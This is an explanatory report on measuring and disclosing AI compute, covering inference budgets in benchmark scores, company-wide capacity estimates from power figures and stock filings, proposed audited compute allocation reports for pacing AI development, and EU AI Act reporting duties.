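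Caching could reverse such a result. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek charges $1.74 per million uncached input tokens, $0.0145 per million cached input tokens, and $3.48 per million output tokens. OpenAI's corresponding prices for GPT-5.4 mini are $0.75, $0.075, and $4.50. If each model processes a million input tokens and writes 20,000 with no caching, V4 Pro costs $1.81 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.84. If 98% of the input is cached, V4 Pro costs $0.12 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.18.

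A comparison can be informative even when the models' budgets differ. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at extra high effort beat Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. A higher score on a smaller budget is strong evidence that a model is better at that task, because the other model had the advantage of a larger budget.

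However, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine (7.4% of the test) on which another model had replaced Fable. Comparing the two models on the same 113 tasks would have been fairer.

### Publishing the curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of inference compute, describing the protocol, and comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. They argue that both ends of the curve are useful because they show what well-funded users could achieve and what people with little money could do.

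AISI published such a curve for The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. It plots the average number of completed steps against total tokens, up to 100 million, and shades the area between the best and worst runs. AISI also gives the number of runs. Three of the models had 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, and a line marks where the samples shrink. Without the line, readers might attribute a jump there to the extra tokens when it came from the change in sample.

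A flat curve doesn't prove that more compute is useless. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a limit on turns or time, or a scaffold that handles long conversations badly, can create an artificial plateau. A benchmark report should therefore describe the scaffold, the feedback and the rule for ending a run, even when it includes the full curve.

Developers sometimes publish scores by effort level, which gives a rougher curve. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks), Claude Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.5 stayed at 5–6% at all effort levels. This is good evidence that Fable 5 benefits more from extra reasoning, but effort levels have no common unit, so comparing how steeply the two curves rise means little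 without token counts.

### What developers publish with their own scores

Recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more about inference than GPT-4's technical report did about training, though much of this information is relative. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises that both models get better results with fewer output tokens. On OpenAI's internal test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor with 22% fewer output tokens. Readers can tell from the percentage that efficiency improved, but not how many tokens a task took.

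The relative costs of OpenAI's models also differ from test to test. GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but 64% as much on Artificial Analysis's index. Part of both savings is because OpenAI cut the price of input and output by 20% and of cached input by 60%.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the time per task alongside scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times came from simulations and depend on chip speed as well as the amount of computation, but they would still help a customer who is waiting for the result.

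Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 names effort levels. It first said that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at maximum effort, but Anthropic corrected this to high effort two days after publication. More effort can lower a score, so a result at maximum effort isn't necessarily a model's best.

A report on a closed model may also need to state which model gave each answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's own apps redirected prompts from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 when safety filters flagged them. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Through the API, the same prompts produced refusals, which testers could score as failures or send to Opus 4.8 themselves. Two careful testers could therefore give Fable 5 the same budget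 and publish different scores.

### Hidden reasoning and benchmarked inference

Providers may want to withhold the text of a model's reasoning because rivals could train on it. That concern doesn't apply to the number of tokens, which providers already give customers for billing.

Computation that produces no tokens is a more awkward problem. According to *GPT-6 Astra Review*, a post on a personal blog, GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning by looping the same query through the model, a technique OpenAI calls recurrent depth. If a model sent every token through all its layers four times, it would use about 8N FLOP per token instead of 2N, so its token count would understate its compute fourfold relative to an ordinary model's.

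The Transparency Index's inference indicator, which Wan and colleagues call "benchmarked inference", could help readers estimate compute from token counts, using the compute and time disclosed for one task on known hardware. If a developer disclosed that writing 1,000 tokens took 4 chip-seconds on an H100, an answer of 50,000 tokens would take about 200 chip-seconds, including any hidden loops.

The rate would depend on context length and how many requests the chip handled at once, so the developer would need to state both. A model that loops more on harder questions would need several measurements. Price and running time are weaker checks on hidden computation because they also depend on profit margins and how busy the service is.

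### What a forecast needs

Forecasters need more than a well-described score. Costa proposes that they publish at least six things:

1. What they are predicting, and for which population of models or tasks
2. The benchmark, its version, the history of its questions, and the formula that links old versions to new ones
3. The exact model, scaffold, tools, judge and inference budget
4. The systems for which both variables in the trend are known, and the assumptions about missing values
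5. The sources, their dependence on one another, and any independent replications
6. A test of the method on past data, with the rules fixed in advance

Only one of these items concerns inference budgets, and Costa's audit shows why the others matter. For the seven systems with time horizons on both versions of METR's task set, a doubling on the older version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one (95% interval roughly 2.0 to 2.6). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the change of test for faster progress, even if every inference budget were known.

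Of the audit's 71 substantive measurements, 52 came from METR's programme. If METR's protocol favoured one kind of model, all 52 could be wrong in the same direction. Costa asks forecasters only to make clear where their extrapolation begins, not to wait for perfect data.

### A sample disclosure

The following disclosure is for Alder 3, an invented closed model. It would fit on a page.

| Training compute | Disclosure |
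|---|---|
| Amount | 3 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Counted | Parameter updates in every stage, answers generated during reinforcement learning, and private synthetic data, including rejected samples |
| Left out | Training of teacher and reward models, abandoned experiments, recomputation |
| Method | Active parameters and tokens, checked against chip-hours |

All scores are averages over five runs per task on the API version of 1 October 2026. Token limits include input, cached input, reasoning and other output. Prices per million tokens are $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output.

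| Inference settings | Software repair | Science questions | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 300 | 60 |
| Effort level | High | Medium (default) | Maximum |
| Token limit per run | 5 million | 64,000 | 50 million |
| Tools | Command line | None | Command line |
| Submissions | One | One | Unlimited, marked right or wrong |
| Handling of flagged prompts | None flagged | Six questions refused, scored as wrong | Safeguards off |
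| Average uncached input tokens | 30,000 | 400 | 500,000 |
| Average cached input tokens | 600,000 | 0 | 14 million |
| Average output tokens | 16,000 | 9,000 | 200,000 |
| Average cost per run | $0.85 | $0.23 | $14.50 |
| Runs stopped by the limit | 2% | 1% | 22% |
| Score at a tenth of the limit | 41% | 48% | 55% |
| Score at the full limit | 64% | 74% | 78% |

Few runs on the science questions reached the limit, so a larger limit alone would add at most about a point. On the hacking challenges, every failed run had run out of tokens, so 78% is a minimum for this setup. The scores at a tenth of the limit come from the same runs, which gives readers a second point on each curve without further runs. METR's warning applies here, because a model told it had a smaller budget might have worked differently.

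### Training compute as a range

Rivals could use the training range for Alder 3, which spans a factor of three, to estimate roughly how much the developer spent. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, training on H100s would cost between $42 million and $125 million.

Rivals would learn much less about the model's design. Suppose one believes that Alder 3's developer used 10 to 40 trillion training tokens. Using N ≈ C / (6D), an exact figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would imply between about 210 and 830 billion active parameters. The published range widens that to between 125 billion and 1.5 trillion. Even these limits are too precise, because the total includes compute used to generate answers and synthetic data, which the formula doesn't cover.

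The range would be a large improvement for analysts. Its midpoint, about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, can't be wrong by more than a factor of 1.7, while Epoch AI's "Confident" grade allows a factor of 3 and its "Speculative" grade about 30. In the invented example of eight models, the published figures alone gave compute growth of 1.7-fold a year, when the true rate was 3.9-fold. If the developers of the two secret models had published ranges of this width, centred on the true values, analysts could have placed growth between 3.5-fold and 4.3-fold a year.

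Developers shouldn't choose where the range begins, since a company could place its true figure near the bottom and appear to have used more compute than it did. Using the same fixed bands for every company would prevent this. The bands would be too coarse for some purposes, because the compute for two models in neighbouring bands could be almost equal or differ nearly ninefold.

Companies have published ranges before. In 2024, AI21 reported to the Index that training Jurassic-2 used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, which is a helpful range. Its range for carbon emissions, 2 to 300 tonnes, is too wide to be of much use.

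### Cost, flattering budgets and dangerous capabilities

Long runs are expensive, so requiring groups to publish full curves could exclude small research groups. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to about 55 billion tokens per model, although runs could end early. But one set of long runs yields every point on the curve, so the extra expense comes from the longest budget, not the number of points. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by ending an evaluation where the estimates are precise enough and continuing where they are uncertain. It seems reasonable to expect full curves from developers and government institutes, and a stated budget with token counts from everyone else.

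Even when budgets are matched, a developer can manipulate the comparison by picking the budget at which its own model leads. It can also try several effort levels and publish the best score. If five levels are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will overstate the model's performance by about 3.5 points on average. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and testers could do the same with budgets. It would be even better to publish the results for every setting tried.

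Curves for dangerous capabilities raise a harder problem because they can show criminals which model to use and how much to spend. The $168 figure for breaking into a hardened network, for example, helps attackers as well as defenders. But it doesn't teach anyone how to break in, and people with access to a model can find out the cost by trying.

Defenders have more trouble finding this out themselves. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used AISI's result to urge organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. The case for publishing cost figures is therefore fairly strong when a provider can block misuse or defenders have time to prepare. It is weaker for a new open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. In that case, a tester might give the full curve to governments first and publish only a broad range of costs.

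## Company-wide compute: power figures, financial filings and audited reports

Some developers that don't publish the training compute of any model still disclose how much compute the whole company has, or what it costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on compute in the 2025 Transparency Index, but OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, and Anthropic reported its compute spending when it applied to list its shares. These totals combine research, training and customer use, so they reveal much less about any one model than a FLOP figure would.

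A company's total compute limits the size of its training runs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. If all of that capacity went to a single run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI would never do this, because it would have nothing left for customers or experiments. Its actual runs must have been smaller, but the total doesn't show by how much, since the same fleet could have trained one model with 10^27 FLOP or twenty with 5 × 10^25 each.

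### OpenAI's power figures

OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later. During 2025, it estimated that it would end the year with 1.9 GW. According to Epoch AI, no other frontier developer has disclosed its power capacity over time.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert gigawatts into chips:

1. Decide what the power figure covers. Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that OpenAI meant the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. If OpenAI included cooling and other building loads, the equipment's share is smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
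2. Work out which chips OpenAI added each year. It mostly rents NVIDIA chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that its additions match the mix NVIDIA was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
3. Divide the added power by the power per chip. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a newer GB200 needs about 2,090.
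4. Express the result in H100 equivalents, using each chip's peak 8-bit speed. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s.

By these numbers, a megawatt supports about 690 H100 equivalents if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's estimated computing capacity therefore grew faster than its power, roughly quadrupling each year while power tripled. Capacity rose from 103,000 H100 equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million).

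Epoch AI checked these estimates against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The $16.3 billion reported for 2025 implies 1.64 million H100 equivalents at the end of the year, very close to the power-based estimate. The $6.8 billion for 2024 implies 506,000, about 30% more than the power-based estimate. It is reassuring that the 2025 figures agree, because the two methods share few inputs.

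Misreading "1.9 GW" could still make the estimate badly wrong. If it includes building loads, the 2025 total falls to just over a million. The figure also probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to about 25%.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish its total computing capacity that doesn't apply to compute figures for single models. A large total can attract investors without revealing how efficiently the company trains its models. In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors a letter that presented its computing capacity as an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

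The same motive is a reason for caution, especially about OpenAI's claims about its rivals. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. The two figures are compatible if much of Anthropic's growth came late in the year or if its Amazon and Google chips were cheaper. Evidence from data centres also supports a large total. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites alone gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, although it is less sure that Anthropic was the only user of the smaller site.

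| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total and its likely division |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total and its likely division |
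| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its data centres in Memphis |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because their AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of that went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Gemini models for businesses. The other half served DeepMind and other uses, such as recommendation systems. Google owned far more compute than OpenAI rented, but it isn't clear that DeepMind had more than OpenAI.

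### What two prospectuses revealed about final runs

Listing on a stock market forces a company to publish accounts it would otherwise keep private. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses disclosed their R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. Denain and Wu had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI without a prospectus.

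| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies disclosed only the total in each case. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by taking the FLOP for each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converting it to dollars:

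cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each period's spending with the models released a quarter later, since a company pays to develop a model before releasing it.

Some of the assumptions strongly affect the estimates. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1–10%. Comparing the geometric means of the two ranges, the appendix's figure makes reinforcement learning about three times as expensive. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, although that is too low because the R&D total still includes the work on Hailuo.

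The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that takes 10% of the money performs 18% of the FLOP. Z.ai's share also has a bias in the other direction, because its total includes fees for rented compute but not the cost of its own hardware.

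Despite these problems, the claim that final runs take a minority of R&D compute is fairly safe. All three shares in the table would still be below half if they were doubled. IBM's report to the Transparency Index also supports the claim, with pretraining at 16% of the company's compute, measured in FLOP.

The exact percentages are much less useful for estimating another company's runs. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

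### Anthropic's S-1

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the company's compute bill. The last two rows are the magazine's own estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
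| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving customers therefore took at most 27% of the bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic doesn't break down its R&D spending further, so readers can't tell how much went to final runs, experiments or employees who use Claude in their work.

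An outsider can try to fill that gap with the shares from Denain and Wu. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the $5.93 billion, they cost about $0.6 to $1.3 billion, which would buy between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. This is a plausible order of magnitude for all the final runs Anthropic paid for in those six months, but not an estimate for any particular Claude model. It also depends on ratios from other companies and a price that Anthropic may not have paid.

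An amended filing in November added third-quarter results. Epoch AI calculated from these results that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

However, spending can grow much faster than compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, and that $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity at well above its long-term contract prices. If this capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour as long-term capacity, and Anthropic had bought none in the previous quarter, its chip-hours would have risen by only about 32%.

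The accounting is changing too. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as expenses when the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly, including about $161 billion of chips from Broadcom, and treats the leases more like investments. Future changes in its reported compute costs could therefore be due partly to how its contracts are structured.

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, object most to what the filing omits. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its models processed for customers, its revenue or cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use. It also doesn't report how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually or how much it earns through each, although their marketplaces bring in more than 40% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware adds that the filing gives no figures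 in gigawatts and doesn't break down the share of each type of chip.

Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report as oil and gas producers do. US rules require those producers to publish how much they extract, their average price and their average production cost, all under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly's proposal is meant for investors. For measuring compute, the most valuable addition would be the capacity in use, because it would remove the need to guess prices. Token volumes would help less without the number of active parameters. Tokens are also harder to standardise than barrels of oil, since companies divide text differently and a cached input token takes far less computation than a new one.

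The filing is even less informative about future compute. The October version left the total for Anthropic's commitments blank. Reuters reported at least $518 billion from an earlier confidential draft, and MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion from the public one. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that these totals aren't interchangeable, because the larger one combines firm obligations with spending that might never happen.

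Companies have legal reasons to get their filings right, and auditors check their annual accounts. But auditors check dollar amounts, not chip-hours or FLOP, and Anthropic's 2026 results are unaudited. Filings also help only with listed companies whose main business is AI models. Google and Meta have published accounts for years without revealing how much compute their AI laboratories use. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, notes that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the public through a journalist, Ed Zitron, rather than a filing.

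### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, two proposals from people concerned about the speed of AI development called for regular reports on how companies divide their compute. Lifland (2026) made the general case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, published on the website of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, described how the reports could work.

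Each company would first log all its workloads, recording the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and, for customer and internal use, whether the output feeds into training.

The company would then convert its chip-hours to a common unit and sort the workloads, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen separate "capabilities" R&D, which helps to make AI more capable, from R&D that has little such effect, such as some safety research. Their example of a finished report looks like this:

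| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The choice of common unit can change the shares considerably. Suppose a company uses 1,000 GB200-hours for research and 1,000 hours on Amazon's Trainium2 chips to serve customers. Research takes half the chip-hours but 79% of the H100-equivalent hours, because by peak 8-bit speed a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and a Trainium2 as 0.66. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

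They suggest a public report every two weeks that gives the method, known discrepancies and an estimated error rate. The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects not classified as capabilities research, which the company would choose at random, weighted by compute. If 10% of that compute were misclassified, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from its description.

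An outside auditor would check the report before anyone relied on it. Lifland divides this work into confirming that the compute auditors can see is allocated as reported and confirming that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. The United Nations considers both the amount and the allocation of compute verifiable now or in the near future, partly because compute is easy to quantify and only a few companies have much of it (*Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025).

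Dean and Larsen are more cautious and don't consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could still limit the error to about 6%. That figure is their own estimate, and the system has not yet been shown to work in practice.

### Measurement and slowing development

Lifland and his colleagues want these reports mainly as a step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI. A government or a group of companies could, for example, cap AI R&D at 10% of each company's compute. Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing requires verifying how companies allocate their compute, including rules that aren't about compute. For instance, a rule that companies must wait before using a new model internally would fail if they could run the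 model on chips the auditors didn't know about.

He also argues that delaying training runs isn't enough, because researchers would keep improving their methods in the meantime and the company could apply all the improvements at once when the delay ended. Limiting R&D compute would slow that research too.

The reports would be useful even to people who oppose pacing. A series of audited R&D shares, combined with total capacity, would show how much compute goes into developing AI and how fast that amount is growing. If OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents and reported the shares in Dean and Larsen's example, about 1.1 million would be used for capabilities R&D. Forecasters such as Whitfill and colleagues, who had to estimate OpenAI's compute from its spending, could use such a figure directly.

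In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend more transparency about automated AI research and faster development of verification technology, even though they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

Lifland considers publishing the reports less necessary than verifying them, since a regulator can enforce a limit with private data. But unpublished reports would be useless to outside analysts. Analysts would also want the company's total compute, because they can't convert a share such as 64% into an amount without it.

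However, analysts could tolerate much larger errors. If Dean and Larsen's 6% means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 20% limit on capabilities R&D could really be using 26%, nearly a third more than the rules allow. The same error would hardly be noticeable in a growth trend where compute quadruples every year.

Using the reports to enforce a limit could make them less accurate, because a company could free up chips for more research each time it labeled a capabilities project as something else. Without a limit, it would gain little by doing this.

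Neither purpose requires the training compute of individual models. Capabilities R&D combines final runs with experiments and data generation, and Dean and Larsen's log records the model for inference but not for research jobs. Companies already know when they are training a model for release, so adding a separate line for final runs would take little extra work. It would replace the indirect estimates Denain and Wu had to make, though the developer would still need to state which items it counted as training.

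### Objections to allocation reports

The categories are open to dispute. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and they count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. A company that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably might call this safety work, while its auditor calls it capabilities work. Erben and colleagues advised against classifying training compute by purpose for a similar reason. Companies could address this by reporting mixed work separately. If mixed work made up 10 of the 64 percentage points in the example, readers would know that capabilities R&D was between 54% and 64%, depending on the definition.

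Companies may also object that this information is confidential. The shares reveal little, and outsiders can already estimate some of them from Anthropic's filing. Reports every two weeks could reveal when a large training run began, but delaying publication by a few months would mostly solve that problem.

The logs are far more sensitive because they point to code, datasets and customers' conversations. Some customers have agreements that the company won't keep their text, so auditors would have to classify that work without reading it. Outside model evaluators have already met this kind of resistance. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies promised them the same access as employees but haven't fully provided it, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

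It also isn't clear who would pay for the audits. The evaluators that AI companies rely on are mostly small nonprofits, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they need a viable business model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a power imbalance between evaluators and companies, as well as potential conflicts of interest. An auditor paid by the company it checks would face the same conflict.

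The largest companies should be able to afford an audit. A hypothetical audit costing $20 million a year would add 0.05% to Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate, but would equal 9% of Z.ai's reported R&D compute spending. Smaller companies would therefore probably need simpler rules.

Concealed workloads are the most serious problem if the reports are used to enforce a limit. An auditor can check every line of a log and still miss work that isn't in it. Outside estimates of capacity are too rough to reveal the missing work. The 90% interval for OpenAI is almost a million H100 equivalents wide, and hidden compute equal to a tenth of the fleet would fit easily inside it. Suppliers' records would be a better check on companies that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Google owns its chips, so auditors would have fewer independent records to compare with Google's.

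Developers have supported outside scrutiny in general terms but have not committed to publishing compute shares. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, that promise concerns safety practices.

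In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that would require audits, place evaluators inside AI companies and control the pace of development. But Anthropic told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It is bringing in evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry.

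## What the law requires developers to report, and to whom

A law can require a developer to notify a regulator that a model has crossed a training compute threshold, to give the regulator the compute figure in confidence, or to publish the figure. The EU requires the notification and the confidential figure, but not publication. California and New York use training compute only to decide which developers and models their laws cover.

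| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Notify a regulator | Give a regulator the figure | Publish the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | Yes, within two weeks | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53, in force | 10^26 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | No | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26 | Yes | Not as a separate item | No |

### The EU AI Act

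Under Article 51 of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk". Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

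Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders couldn't tell from this list how far a model is above 10^25. They also couldn't be sure that a listed model is above it, because the Commission can put a model in the class for reasons other than compute.

Article 53 applies to smaller models too. Developers must keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a developer that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the computational resources used. An energy figure estimated this way can't be used to check the compute figure, because it is calculated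 from that figure.

The annex doesn't specify how precise the figures must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, specifies this in a documentation form. The form also lists the intended readers of each item, who may include the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and "downstream" firms that build products on the model.

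| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion | The same range |
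| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample inference task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The second significant figure for training compute is rather optimistic, given that the Commission's guidelines tolerate an error of 30%.

The form has no column for the public, and signatories need only consider whether they could publish some of the information. The authorities receive information only after the AI Office requests it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to keep the information confidential.

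*VERA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI deployments against the Act, points out that a downstream firm using an open-weight model may be unable to observe the model's training compute or energy. The tool can measure the energy used by the firm's own tests (0.0169 kilowatt-hours for one set of tests on Llama 3.1 8B), but this doesn't show how much compute or energy went into training.

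Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from providing this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, about a third of the systemic-risk threshold, could therefore be exempt if the licence met the Act's conditions. The exemption has little effect on compute estimates when the developer publishes its token count anyway, as DeepSeek did.

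### What the AI Office could work out from the form

The form gives the AI Office a good deal more than a total. Its sample entries, which the Commission did not mean as a description of one model, include 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens. If they did belong to one model, the Office could estimate its active parameters, which have no field of their own:

N ≈ C / (6D) = 2.4 × 10^25 / (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 270 billion

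The sample inference task provides a second way to estimate active parameters. At 2N FLOP per token, ignoring attention, a model that uses 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens also has about 270 billion active parameters. If the two estimates differed widely, the discrepancy would need an explanation from the developer.

The chip-days provide a third check. The form's examples are 4 × 10^5 days on A100s and 2 × 10^5 on H100s. At their 16-bit peak rates, the chips would perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so a true total of 2.4 × 10^25 would require a utilisation of 86%. Since 30–50% is typical, an official comparing these entries should ask whether the developer had trained with 8-bit numbers or miscounted its chips. Outsiders could spot a similar inconsistency in Writer's figures because those were public, but only officials can check the entries on the EU's form.

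### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information, evaluate models, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. According to the same page, the AI Office prefers to try informal "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers.

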